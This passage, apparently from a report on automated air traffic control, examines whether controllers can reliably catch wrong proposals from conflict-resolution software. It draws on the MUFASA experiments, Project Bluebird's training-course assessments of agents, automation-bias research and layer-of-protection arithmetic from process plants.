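Every proposal in MUFASA was safe, so the experiment shows only that controllers reject fewer safe proposals when these match their own style. If one in 500 of the clearances that controllers substitute is dangerous, as assumed earlier, accepting 18.4 more of every 100 safe proposals would prevent about 37 dangerous clearances per 100,000 safe proposals. But MUFASA did not test whether controllers would also accept more unsafe proposals because these looked familiar, which could cancel the gain.

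### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own work. Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran further simulations to find out why, with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*).

One possible reason is that people do not always solve the same conflict the same way. Each participant faced the same right-angle conflict between aircraft A and B four times, hidden among other scenes. How consistent they looked depended on what the researchers compared.

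| What the participant did consistently | Participants, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Moved only A, or only B | 4 and 2 |
| Turned an aircraft right, whichever one it was | 7 |
| Turned the same aircraft right | 3 |
| Made A pass behind B, by moving either aircraft | 7 |
| Turned the chosen aircraft behind the other | 7 |
| Turned the chosen aircraft in front of the other | 4 |

Ten of the 14 controllers were consistent in all four runs by at least one definition, and the others were consistent in three. Westin found the same pattern in a thesis that pooled manual solutions from several experiments. Controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as whether an aircraft should pass behind or in front of another, but not about which way to turn it or by how many degrees.

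This could explain many of the rejections. A controller whose rule is to turn one aircraft behind the other might turn aircraft A one day and aircraft B two weeks later. MUFASA would have counted a replay of A's turn as a perfect match, even though the controller would now turn B.

Controllers might also have rejected the replays because they distrusted software. The researchers gave five experienced controllers advice labelled as coming from either a human controller or automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, so acceptance could hardly differ between the labels. But they rated the advice labelled as human somewhat safer and closer to their own way of working, though the solutions were the same. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, and one said they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions.

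The last possibility was that the display had shown too little. Nine trainees used both the simplified diagram from MUFASA, which showed conflicts only at the aircraft's present speed, and the full solution space diagram. They found the full diagram more cluttered but said it made the reason for a solution easier to understand. The choice of diagram made no difference to how often they accepted the advice.

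Inconsistency is the best supported of these explanations, although the follow-up did not test it directly against the rejections at Shannon. The follow-up also only weakly supports the original finding, since the trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their style and 12 of 18 that did not. MAHALO later found that personalized advice had inconsistent effects. The case for strategic conformance therefore depends heavily on the 16 controllers at Shannon.

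### A second opinion that always agrees

Advice that matches the controller's own plan may be useless as a second opinion, even if it is easier to approve. Suppose the controller's plan and the software's are each unsafe in one conflict in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both plans are unsafe in only one conflict in a million. When one plan is unsafe, the other is nearly always safe, so the two differ and the controller has a reason to look again. Software that copied the controller exactly would be unsafe in the same conflicts as the controller, and no disagreement would ever prompt a second look.

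One safety argument for copying controllers comes from Kirwan and Flynn, who studied a proposed Eurocontrol tool called CORA. They argued that controllers would more easily notice a malfunction in software that normally behaved like a good controller, because its output would suddenly look strange. But they also listed the opposing argument, that such software would repeat the controller's mistakes, which would look normal.

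Controllers may reject better advice because it differs from how they work. An algorithm might find that turning aircraft A in front of aircraft B saves both flights time and leaves 8 miles between them. A controller who always turns aircraft behind might reject this as a manoeuvre that needs watching. Timing can cause a mismatch too. Controllers using the American conflict-detection tool URET felt that its warnings often came after they had found the conflict themselves, and they used it mainly to amend routes and replace paper flight strips. Zou and colleagues blame such mismatches, along with poor transparency and missing operational constraints, for the small number of decision tools that have entered service.

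Personal settings are one way to narrow the gap, but someone has to find out what the controller prefers, and asking may not work. In the follow-up experiment, seven participants consistently made A pass behind B, yet none said afterwards that they would do this, and four said they would take B behind A. Personal settings also complicate handovers, because the colleague who takes over the sector has to understand traffic the software has arranged to suit someone else's preferences.

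Westin and colleagues suggest using close conformance when a tool is new, then reducing it as trust grows, so that controllers can gradually learn better solutions from the software. This addresses a problem, since controllers learn to trust a system by using it but may not use one they don't yet trust. However, controllers who trust software because it agrees with them have learned little about how good its advice is when it disagrees. Westin's thesis warns that personalised systems can raise trust regardless of how well they perform. If designers reduce conformance, they should tell controllers when the advice starts to change.

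Designers could instead follow the habits of the group. CORA was meant to offer a ranked list of solutions drawn from what controllers as a group had done. This avoids resetting the software at each handover, but a group may have no single habit to copy. Software that always turned the chosen aircraft behind the other would have matched seven of the 14 Swedish participants and contradicted four. Group norms are probably more useful for ruling out plans that any qualified controller would call poor, such as a route with needless turns, than for picking a single plan. The algorithm can then choose among the remaining plans.

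An alternative to changing the software is to train controllers in what the algorithm tries to minimise and in telling unfamiliar solutions from unsafe ones. A solution space diagram would help, because a controller can see that a turn in front of another aircraft leaves enough room, even if they dislike the turn. MUFASA and its follow-up did not test such training. A good test would include safe but unfamiliar advice and unsafe but familiar advice, and would measure whether trained controllers could tell them apart.

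### Software on a trainee's course

Controllers already accept unfamiliar solutions from one another, partly because they know their colleagues are qualified. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports fieldwork showing that training and validation give controllers a baseline of trust in people they have not worked with. Controllers still make their intentions more explicit and work more formally with a newcomer than with a familiar, experienced colleague, with whom they may use shortcuts and leave some agreements implicit.

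An algorithm has no such qualification, so a controller has little reason to trust an odd proposal from it. Project Bluebird's Machine Basic Training is meant to supply comparable evidence by grading software on a course that human trainees take. Carvell and colleagues adapted the NATS college's five-month basic course, which has to meet content requirements set by the UK's aviation regulator. Students on that course work through about 30 practice exercises in an invented sector called Medway before they take exercises they have not seen. The software agents get equivalent practice and take the same unseen exercises.

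An agent's assessment consists of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each run, grades four competencies from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The assessor has no fixed pass mark. An isolated small error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but repeated errors may. The machine version leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake, which the course also assesses.

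To check whether grades depended on the instructor, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 scenarios, a mixture of human and software runs. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64. A value of 1 means all instructors ranked the runs in the same order, and seven instructors scoring at random would average about 0.14. The average correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59, so they agreed well on which runs were clearly better but could differ over close ones. A single instructor's grade is therefore fairly noisy, which is a good reason to have an assessor weigh several reports. The instructors were about as consistent when grading software as when grading trainees.

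Carvell and colleagues tested both the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon in January 2025, then retested a revised Hawk in August.

| Agent and test | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The written reports made some faults easy to fix. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to the levels agreed with the next sector, and one missed its level by enough to involve two sectors above. Its developers gave those levels higher priority and made Hawk look for conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left the sector at its agreed level.

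Falcon always met its exit conditions because its developers had built them in as a constraint. It scored lower than Hawk on controlling, partly because it preferred highly efficient paths to the orderly, repeatable methods that the college teaches. Better advice can look wrong in an examination for this reason. Instructors had good reason to value repeatable methods, which help a supervisor predict what comes next, but the grade does not distinguish hard-to-follow solutions from poor ones.

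An agent's grade also depends on the computer it runs on. Richard Cannon of NATS said in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that developers had shortened one agent's planning horizon so that it could respond in real time during the first trials. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed, which Cannon blamed on processing power rather than the agent's method. A controller would still be right to judge the agent by the version in use, because that version makes the proposals.

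### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

Hawk never lost separation in its retest, but it failed on safety because it broke the college's rule that aircraft should stay apart even without further instructions. Instructors call this "ensuring separation".

Suppose aircraft A is at 30,000 feet and wants to climb to 36,000. Aircraft B is cruising at 34,000 feet and will cross A's path in three and a half minutes. If A climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will reach 36,000 feet in three minutes and cross 2,000 feet above B. An algorithm that checks only the predicted paths could clear A to climb to 36,000 feet.

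But an aircraft that is heavier than expected, or whose crew starts the climb late, takes longer to climb. If A averaged 1,200 feet a minute, it would be at 34,200 feet when it met B, only 200 feet above it. The controller would have to notice the slow climb and stop it in time. If the controller instead clears A only to 33,000 feet, A levels off 1,000 feet below B whatever its rate of climb, and stays there if the radio fails. The controller can clear A to continue climbing once the aircraft have passed.

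| A's clearance | Gap if A climbs as predicted | Gap if A climbs slowly | What the controller must do before they cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to 36,000 feet | 2,000 feet | 200 feet | Watch A's climb and step in if it is slow |
| Climb to 33,000 feet | 1,000 feet | 1,000 feet | Nothing further to keep the two apart |

With the first clearance, the predicted gap is larger and the aircraft would usually pass safely, so a test that counted only losses of separation would rarely flag it. Hawk's assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation over three 30-minute runs, or one such failure every 15 minutes on average.

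Because of this difference, a controller who approves the climb to 36,000 feet also accepts the job of watching A for the next three and a half minutes. If an agent often makes such proposals, the controller could end up with several climbs to watch at once. Each proposal would look acceptable by itself, but the controller might be unable to keep all the climbs safe if something went wrong.

Bluebird's developers now treat the two standards separately. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) lists loss of separation and "technical safety", meaning whether the agent used a fail-safe method, as separate measures. Kent and colleagues say the planned tests of the newer agent, Mallard, will assess whether it keeps aircraft apart under realistic uncertainty about how the aircraft carry out clearances.

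Passing the basic course would not make an agent ready for service. The course covers less than real control work, and human controllers need further training and a validation for each sector before they work there unsupervised. The next step was to be a trial with live data, which the journalists Karp and Iannotta reported was planned for 2026. An agent would receive the same traffic information as controllers at NATS's Swanwick centre but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft. The project has yet to publish results from the trial. It could show how an agent handles real traffic, but no real crew would receive the agent's clearances. Once the agent turned a simulated aircraft that the controller had left alone, the two would be managing different traffic, and their later decisions would be harder to compare.

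### How controllers come to trust a tool

Controllers keep reassessing whether a tool is good enough. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) draws on observations of work in two UK operations rooms and conversations with 12 controllers. One said a conflict-detection tool could overload its user with warnings, at least half of them about conflicts that "were never conflicts", and that the skill was to weed these out. Another, who thought their tool was right about 90 percent of the time, knew where to be careful, having "been caught out here before".

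Controllers learn where a tool is dependable and where it is weak. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge the tool's "trust contours". They conclude that AI tools need not be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise these strengths and weaknesses. Controllers also share what they learn with others in their watch, the group that works the same shifts. Different watches use the same tools in somewhat different ways.

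Procter and colleagues found that an agent could be transparent and safe and still not be trusted if its work fell below professional standards. This helps to explain why the controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon grew more critical as they saw mistakes recur.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe how controllers check a tool they doubt. The controllers draw on their understanding of how it works, compare it with other tools, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone. To preserve the skill these checks need, Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating people between roles and keeping some hands-on controlling.

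Experience with a warning tool may not carry over to software that proposes clearances. When half of the warnings are false, a controller can learn the pattern within a few shifts. If an algorithm made one unsafe proposal in 10,000 and a controller saw 50 proposals a shift, they would see an unsafe one about every 200 shifts, and learning a pattern from personal experience would take decades. Thirty controllers who pooled their records would between them see one about every seven shifts each, so a control centre would need to collect and share these cases. It would have to start again, at least in part, whenever an update changed the kinds of mistake the algorithm makes.

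## Why wrong proposals get approved

A controller who sees one unsafe proposal every 200 shifts has about a minute to recognise it, and it looks much like the sound ones. Whether approval reduces risk depends on how often the controller catches unsafe proposals and how safe the controller's own solutions are after rejecting a proposal.

### The supervisor as an error detector

In a hypothetical example, an algorithm makes 1,000 proposals, of which 1 percent are wrong. The supervisor catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the sound ones. Four wrong proposals get through, and the supervisor replaces about 50 sound proposals with their own solutions. Developers then improve the algorithm until only 0.1 percent of its proposals are wrong. The supervisor now rarely encounters errors and catches only 30 percent of them, so an average of 0.7 wrong proposals per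 1,000 get through.

The table adds a third case with an even better algorithm and keeps the earlier assumption that one in 500 of the supervisor's own solutions is dangerous.

| Per 1,000 proposals | 1 in 100 wrong, 60% caught | 1 in 1,000 wrong, 30% caught | 1 in 10,000 wrong, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals approved | 4 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Dangerous solutions from the supervisor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
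| Total with review | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Total without review | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Effect of review | 5.9 fewer | 0.2 fewer | 0.07 more |

The airspace gets safer from left to right, but the supervisor contributes less and in the last case does harm.

To find where the harm begins, let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, d the share of wrong proposals the supervisor catches, f the share of sound proposals the supervisor rejects, and h the chance that the supervisor's own solution is dangerous. Without review, the dangerous share is p. With review, it is:

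p(1 − d) + h[pd + (1 − p)f]

The first term is the wrong proposals that the supervisor approves. The bracket counts every proposal that the supervisor replaces, rightly or wrongly. Review makes things worse when:

h(1 − p)f > pd(1 − h)

When p and h are both small, this condition is approximately hf > pd. If f is 5 percent, d is 30 percent and h is one in 500, review does harm when the algorithm is wrong in fewer than about one in 3,000 proposals.

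That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The controllers in MUFASA rejected a quarter of the safe proposals that copied their own solutions. If f were 25 percent, review would do harm when the algorithm was wrong in fewer than about one in 600 proposals.

The value of h may also be far from one in 500. According to an older estimate published by the Flight Safety Foundation, European airspace with prescribed minima had about 150 losses of separation per million flights, or one for every 100,000 instructions given en route. If a supervisor's own solutions were that safe, review would be worthwhile as long as the algorithm was wrong at least once in 600,000 proposals. But the estimate is probably too favourable, because it describes controllers who had been working the traffic themselves, not supervisors who had to think of an alternative in the last minute, and it leaves out poor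 instructions that someone corrected in time. Simulator trials would have to measure h for the people and software in question.

### More cautious or less able

A supervisor may go from catching 60 percent of wrong proposals to catching 30 percent, either because they now demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything or because they have become worse at telling wrong proposals from sound ones.

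Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a supervisor can tell wrong proposals from sound ones and how readily the supervisor rejects proposals. It assumes that each proposal raises some suspicion, which varies along a bell curve and is higher on average for wrong proposals. The supervisor rejects any proposal that raises more suspicion than some threshold. The distance between the curves for wrong and sound proposals, d′, measures the supervisor's ability to tell them apart. It equals z(d) − z(f), where d is the percentage of wrong proposals rejected, f is the percentage of sound proposals rejected, and z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve.

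A supervisor who catches 60 percent of errors and rejects 5 percent of sound proposals has a d′, a measure of how well they tell the two apart, of 1.90. If they only raise their threshold for rejecting proposals, d′ stays the same, and when they catch 30 percent of errors they reject just 0.8 percent of sound proposals. Raising the threshold is reasonable as errors become rarer, because when errors are ten times rarer, the same suspicion is roughly ten times less likely to be right. With so few mistaken rejections, review would remain worthwhile as long as the algorithm was wrong at least about once in 20,000 proposals.

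In the illustrative example, however, mistaken rejections stay at 5 percent while detection halves, so d′ falls to 1.12, meaning the supervisor has become less able to spot errors. Only about one in 170 of their rejections would be justified, which would give them little encouragement to keep trying. A control centre that records only how often supervisors reject proposals cannot tell which kind of supervisor it has, because it doesn't know which proposals were wrong.

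### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A controller who approves a turn into another aircraft's path makes an error of commission, while one who misses a conflict because no alert sounded makes an error of omission. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to advice that fails to appear.

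Complacency means monitoring automation less closely than is safe. In their review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. A controller with three crews waiting on the radio saves time by looking away from software that has been right 5,000 times, which causes no problem until the software is wrong.

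Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Little evidence therefore supports telling supervisors to "remain vigilant".

Automation bias also affects teams, and two controllers run each en-route sector. If each independently caught 30 percent of wrong proposals, together they would miss 49 percent, compared with 70 percent for one controller alone. But a planning controller who sees the same proposal on the same kind of screen, and knows that a colleague is checking it, may reduce the misses by much less. Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety case is valid only if the two checks are independent, which the research gives reason to doubt.

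### Losing the picture and the skill

Controllers who issue every clearance themselves know where each aircraft is and where they want it to go. Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher, calls this being "in the loop" and contrasts it with being "on the loop", where a person only makes sure that the automation does its job but must be ready to take over (*In, On, and Out of the Loop*, 2024). Supervisors on the loop still need the knowledge that controlling used to give them, but now have to get it by watching.

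If they do not, they can fail to detect a problem, or detect it but not understand the traffic well enough to do anything about it. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) takes both failures from earlier research on vigilance. A controller might see that the proposed turn for aircraft A is wrong but forget that a third aircraft to the left is about to climb. If they turn A left instead, that could be as dangerous as the proposal. In the formula, losing the traffic picture lowers d and raises h.

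Skill fades more slowly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing largely on industrial process control. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and handle its failures. Handling failures takes unusual skill, which people used to maintain by doing the routine work. Four decades later, Badea and colleagues consider the problem unresolved. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA (2025), warns that as AI takes on more tasks, controllers may become less proficient at resolving conflicts by hand and making decisions under pressure.

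Accounts differ on whether working air traffic controllers in one survey reported trusting automated systems too much and losing manual skills. Cindy Hendrikse, who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for a doctorate in aviation law. Hendrikse attributes both findings to the survey in the University of Cape Town's *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025) and in a 2026 article for allAfrica. But the abstract of Hendrikse's thesis, *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* (2025), attributes them to the review of earlier research. All three accounts agree that the surveyed controllers had more work when automation failed.

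The survey also found that controllers follow operational procedures whether or not the procedures are accurate. They may treat the software's proposals the same way, especially if a manager has told them to use the software. Although most respondents distrusted AI, none could say how air traffic management already uses it. Distrust of AI can't help a controller catch a wrong proposal if the controller doesn't know that a learned model produced it.

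### Controllers with imperfect aids

Some of the most relevant experiments gave professional controllers software that detected conflicts, then made it fail. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which pilots choose more of their own routes. Controllers performed better and had a lower workload when the software was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without it.

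So an aid that helps on average can leave people worse off than no aid when it fails. But this result concerns only one conflict, and the aid detected conflicts without proposing solutions. The controllers who missed the conflict had to find it without an alert from the software. Judging a proposal is easier in one respect, because the proposal directs the controller's attention to the aircraft involved.

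Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared aids that failed in different ways. With reliable support, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. With imperfect support, their performance fell significantly, and weak evidence suggested that it fell further when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary check of two aircraft, whereas a missed conflict gives the controller no cue to look. Controllers with the imperfect aid also felt more confident about working without it, which suggests that they had noticed its faults, though this did not restore their performance.

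Contrary evidence comes from a US government study, *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016). Eight controllers completed 12 sessions with a conflict probe, which warns of future conflicts. A technical fault made the probe less reliable than planned in many runs, but it still improved the controllers' performance when it appeared on the radar controller's own screen. They did not use it when it appeared only on the assistant's screen. They also found the many yellow alerts in the older version of the software, which rank below red ones, distracting and a nuisance.

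These results are compatible if the benefit depends on how much of the work the controller still does. The controllers in the US study were working busy traffic themselves and could use the probe as a second opinion. A supervisor who waits for proposals has less to compare them with.

Newer work has begun to examine software that both detects and solves conflicts. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used simulated air traffic control to study people who had both a simpler aid, which helps them analyse a situation, and a more advanced one, which goes further towards deciding or acting. It concludes that having both could help if the advanced aid fails and the simpler one keeps working, but could do harm if both fail. A conflict alert could therefore be a good check on a proposed turn, unless the alert and the proposal both relied on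 the same wrong position for aircraft B. In that case, the absence of an alert would make the turn look safer.

Recent experiments rarely last long enough to reproduce the conditions that worried Bainbridge. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, the en-route simulation had three eight-minute phases: high automation, ordinary tools, and high automation with malfunctions. The 204 participants in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* were undergraduates who had never been controllers, so they had no controlling skills that could have faded. Such studies can isolate the effect of one display or one kind of failure, but they cannot show what a controller notices after two years in which almost nothing went wrong, so their detection rates are probably too high.

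### When half the alerts are false

Controllers already supervise software that is often wrong, since many conflict alerts concern aircraft that would have stayed apart anyway. Frequent false alerts might lead controllers to ignore real ones too, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in recorded US traffic in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They classed 45 percent of 495 alerts at en-route centres as false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28 to 58 percent.

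The study found no cry-wolf effect. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody responded to, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that controllers at those centres responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reached the same conclusion with a slightly different count of 497 alerts from five facilities, 47 percent of them false.

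Other estimates of the false-alert rate are higher. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 percent of en-route conflict alerts were a nuisance, as were 91 percent of en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low. They judged this by how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, not by whether the aircraft would have lost separation. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months of operation in upper airspace in West Africa and judged 313 of them false. Controllers there received nearly one false alert a day and a real one every five or six months. The US finding does not show that controllers would keep responding when nearly all alerts are false.

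It also offers limited reassurance about proposals. The American controllers coped with false alerts because they were controlling the traffic and had usually found the conflict already. If software found and solved the conflicts, that protection would weaken. Wrong proposals would also be much rarer than false alerts. They would be harder to spot too, because a wrong turn can look reasonable, while a controller can usually tell that an alert is unnecessary by looking at the aircraft.

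When a conflict was difficult to visualise, controllers relied more on the alert system to find it, yet acted less readily when the alert came. Two aircraft changing level at different rates might be such a case, since a radar screen shows their levels only as numbers. The finding suggests that errors would be hardest to catch in these conflicts, where a supervisor would most need the software's help and be least able to check it.

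### Showing how confident the software is

A confidence figure can help supervisors decide where to spend their time. In another hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a supervisor who gives each the same attention catches six. The software then marks 100 proposals as doubtful. The supervisor studies these closely and catches 80 percent of the errors in them, but only 10 percent of those in the other 900.

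| Wrong proposals that the software marks as doubtful | Errors caught among marked proposals | Errors caught among the rest | Total caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The marks therefore help only if they cover more than about seven of the ten errors. Software may mark errors well when it detects complicated traffic or an uncertain forecast, but it will do so badly when its data are wrong, because it can then assign high confidence to a dangerous turn.

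Experiments give little support for relying on displayed probabilities. The pilots in the NASA study checked less when they saw a probability, and overall accuracy on the law-school test questions hardly changed.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports project fake weapons onto X-ray scans so that baggage screeners see weapons more often. Research cited by Badea and colleagues found that this improves detection. An air traffic centre could mix known wrong proposals with real ones, so that supervisors see an error every few shifts instead of every few years.

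Planted errors would also measure how often supervisors catch wrong proposals, which ordinary records cannot do. Estimating a detection rate of around 30 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 planted errors. A centre with 30 controllers, each seeing one every two shifts, would reach that number in under six shifts per controller. It could then repeat the measurement after every software update and give the results to the regulator.

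A screener who misses a fake gun does no harm, but if a controller approves a fake clearance, it must never reach the cockpit. The centre would need a separate system to block it and would have to show that this system works. The fake would also occupy a controller who may have a real conflict to solve. Badea and colleagues add that repeated fake threats can desensitise people to real ones.

In one experiment, automation controlled all the aircraft representing real traffic in a simulated en-route sector, while supervisors monitored it and steered fictional aircraft by hand. The fictional aircraft were blue and had a different shape, so nobody could mistake them for real traffic. Supervisors had to keep them clear of all other aircraft, which required knowing where the real aircraft were going. The automation showed small anomalies and then failed, after which the supervisor had to control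 everything.

Participants reported in their own ratings that the fictional aircraft helped them concentrate and made the work less boring, though some found them distracting. Badea and colleagues warn that this distraction could compromise safety, and they call for longer studies with professional controllers. Steering fictional aircraft gives controllers practice in resolving conflicts and helps them maintain the traffic picture, but it doesn't give them practice in rejecting a plausible clearance, which is the skill that approval requires.

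### Having the supervisor decide first

A supervisor who chooses a solution before seeing the software's proposal cannot simply adopt the proposal, and any difference between the two is a reason to look again. The American conflict-alert data show this working in routine operations, since controllers who had acted before the alert did not depend on it.

The main drawback is time, since solving the head-on conflict unaided could take most of the minute available. Many disagreements would also be harmless, because controllers solve the same conflict in different ways. If half of the comparisons produced a mismatch and only one in 1,000 proposals was wrong, supervisors would soon learn that a mismatch rarely indicates a wrong proposal.

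A less demanding arrangement is to have the controller find the conflict and let the software solve it. Badea and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Mercer and colleagues in which taking part in conflict detection improved controllers' awareness of the traffic, even though software resolved every conflict. Before the proposed turn appeared, the controller would already know which aircraft were involved and roughly where they would meet. Nobody has shown that this makes controllers reject a larger share of wrong turns, but it would restore some of the knowledge they need to check a proposal.

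Asking supervisors questions about the traffic achieves less. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder regularly asked people questions to keep them engaged while they supervised highly automated traffic. According to Badea and colleagues, the questions reduced the peak in workload when the automation failed, but did not improve how well people then controlled the traffic by hand. Answering a question about an aircraft evidently gives less practice than steering it.

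### Manual work and lighter traffic

Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating controllers between supervising and manual control, which should preserve the skill they need when they reject a proposal. This mainly keeps h low in the formula. It may also raise d, because controllers who still solve conflicts themselves can compare a proposal with what they would have done. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, so rotation may do little during the hours when controllers supervise.

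Software could also leave some flights to the controller throughout the shift. Badea and colleagues discuss this as an alternative to fictional aircraft, since it keeps the controller active without adding anything to the screen. But the automation may handle its own flights in ways that disrupt the controller's plan for the rest.

Barshi recommends "proper paranoia", the expectation that a reliable system may misbehave at any minute. The evidence against training and warnings as a cure for automation bias also counts against telling controllers to think this way. Barshi's advice to designers has better support. He wants automation to show its current state, signal coming changes and show when the conditions for a change are not met, because silent automation gives the supervisor no cue to intervene. Poor feedback was one reason the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed errors.

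Limiting the traffic per supervisor addresses the cause that Parasuraman and Manzey identified, competition for attention. MUFASA gives some support for this, since its controllers accepted more proposals in busy scenes than in quiet ones, although all the proposals were safe. The time each check takes also limits how much traffic one supervisor can handle. Suppose each proposal takes a minute to check and proposals arrive at random. The chance that another arrives before the supervisor finishes the current one is 33 percent at 24 proposals an hour and 18 percent at 12.

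A supervisor with too little to do becomes bored and stops watching closely. *Evaluation Results* (2018), from the European project MINIMA, describes software that used brain activity and other signals to track controllers' attention during highly automated arrival management, and was meant to counter lapses. A simpler solution is to limit how many proposals a supervisor must judge and fill the remaining time with aircraft that they control themselves. This would give up some of the extra capacity that justified the automation, such as the 25 percent gain in DLR's simulations. A centre that wanted to keep the full gain would have to show that its supervisors still caught errors at that level of traffic.

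## Human approval and automatic protection in industrial control rooms

Process plants also depend on people who sometimes miss problems. In safety calculations, engineers typically assume that an operator who receives an alarm will fail to deal with its cause one time in ten. They therefore install equipment that can stop the process even if the operator does nothing.

### Four safeguards on one column

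Suppose a distillation column handles a flammable liquid, and too much feed could fill it and push liquid into pipes meant for gas. Normally, a process controller measures the liquid level and adjusts a valve to hold it at 50 percent. If the level reaches 80 percent, an alarm sounds and the operator should cut the feed. At 90 percent, a safety instrumented system shuts off the feed automatically, using its own sensor, logic and valve. If the pressure still climbs too high, a relief valve opens and releases the contents to a safe place, such as a flare.

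An optimising algorithm usually sends new setpoints to the process controllers, such as a level of 55 percent instead of 50. A learning algorithm may replace a process controller and move the valve itself. Both are part of normal control, so the other safeguards have to work when the algorithm is wrong. Plants therefore run the shutdown system on separate hardware, where the algorithm cannot raise the 90 percent limit, disable the shutdown or reopen a valve that the system has closed. The algorithm should also be unable to change or silence alarms, because it could otherwise remove the warning about its own mistake.

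### The arithmetic of protection layers

To check whether these safeguards are enough, engineers use layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often normal control will fail in a way that calls on the other layers, which they call a demand. They then multiply that rate by the probability that each layer fails when needed. Suppose the column has a demand once in ten years, the operator fails one time in ten, and the shutdown system fails five times in a thousand. The relief valve protects against pressure and may not prevent an overflow, so the calculation leaves it out:

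0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 overflows a year

The accident would happen once in 20,000 years on average. Without the operator it would happen once in 2,000 years, and without the shutdown system once in 100 years. If the company's limit for this kind of accident were once in 100,000 years, the column would still need another layer of protection.

A plant can claim little better than one demand on its automatic protection every ten years from ordinary control equipment. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, limits the claim for a system not built for safety to one failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. A good operating record would not justify a much better figure for a learning algorithm, because the plant would need about 3,000 years of operation without a demand to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the algorithm causes one less than once in 1,000 years.

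An algorithm can also change how often operators fail. Suppose it controls the column so well that demands fall to once in 20 years, but operators get so little practice that they fail three times in ten. The overflow rate rises to 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.005, or 7.5 in 100,000 a year, 50 percent higher than before. The algorithm improves safety only if it reduces demands by a larger factor than it increases the operators' chance of failing.

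### What earns an operator credit

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, limits the risk reduction claimed for a protection layer that runs on the ordinary control system to a factor of 10. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* applies the same limit to an ordinary safety alarm with an operator response. The lowest failure rate for an operator in HSE's table is one in 100, but the alarm equipment would have to be correspondingly reliable.

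Companies have interpreted the evidence very differently. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credited them with reducing it by a factor of 100. Even the usual factor of 10 assumes that the operator succeeds 90 percent of the time. Logerot asks in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* whether plants do enough to ensure this.

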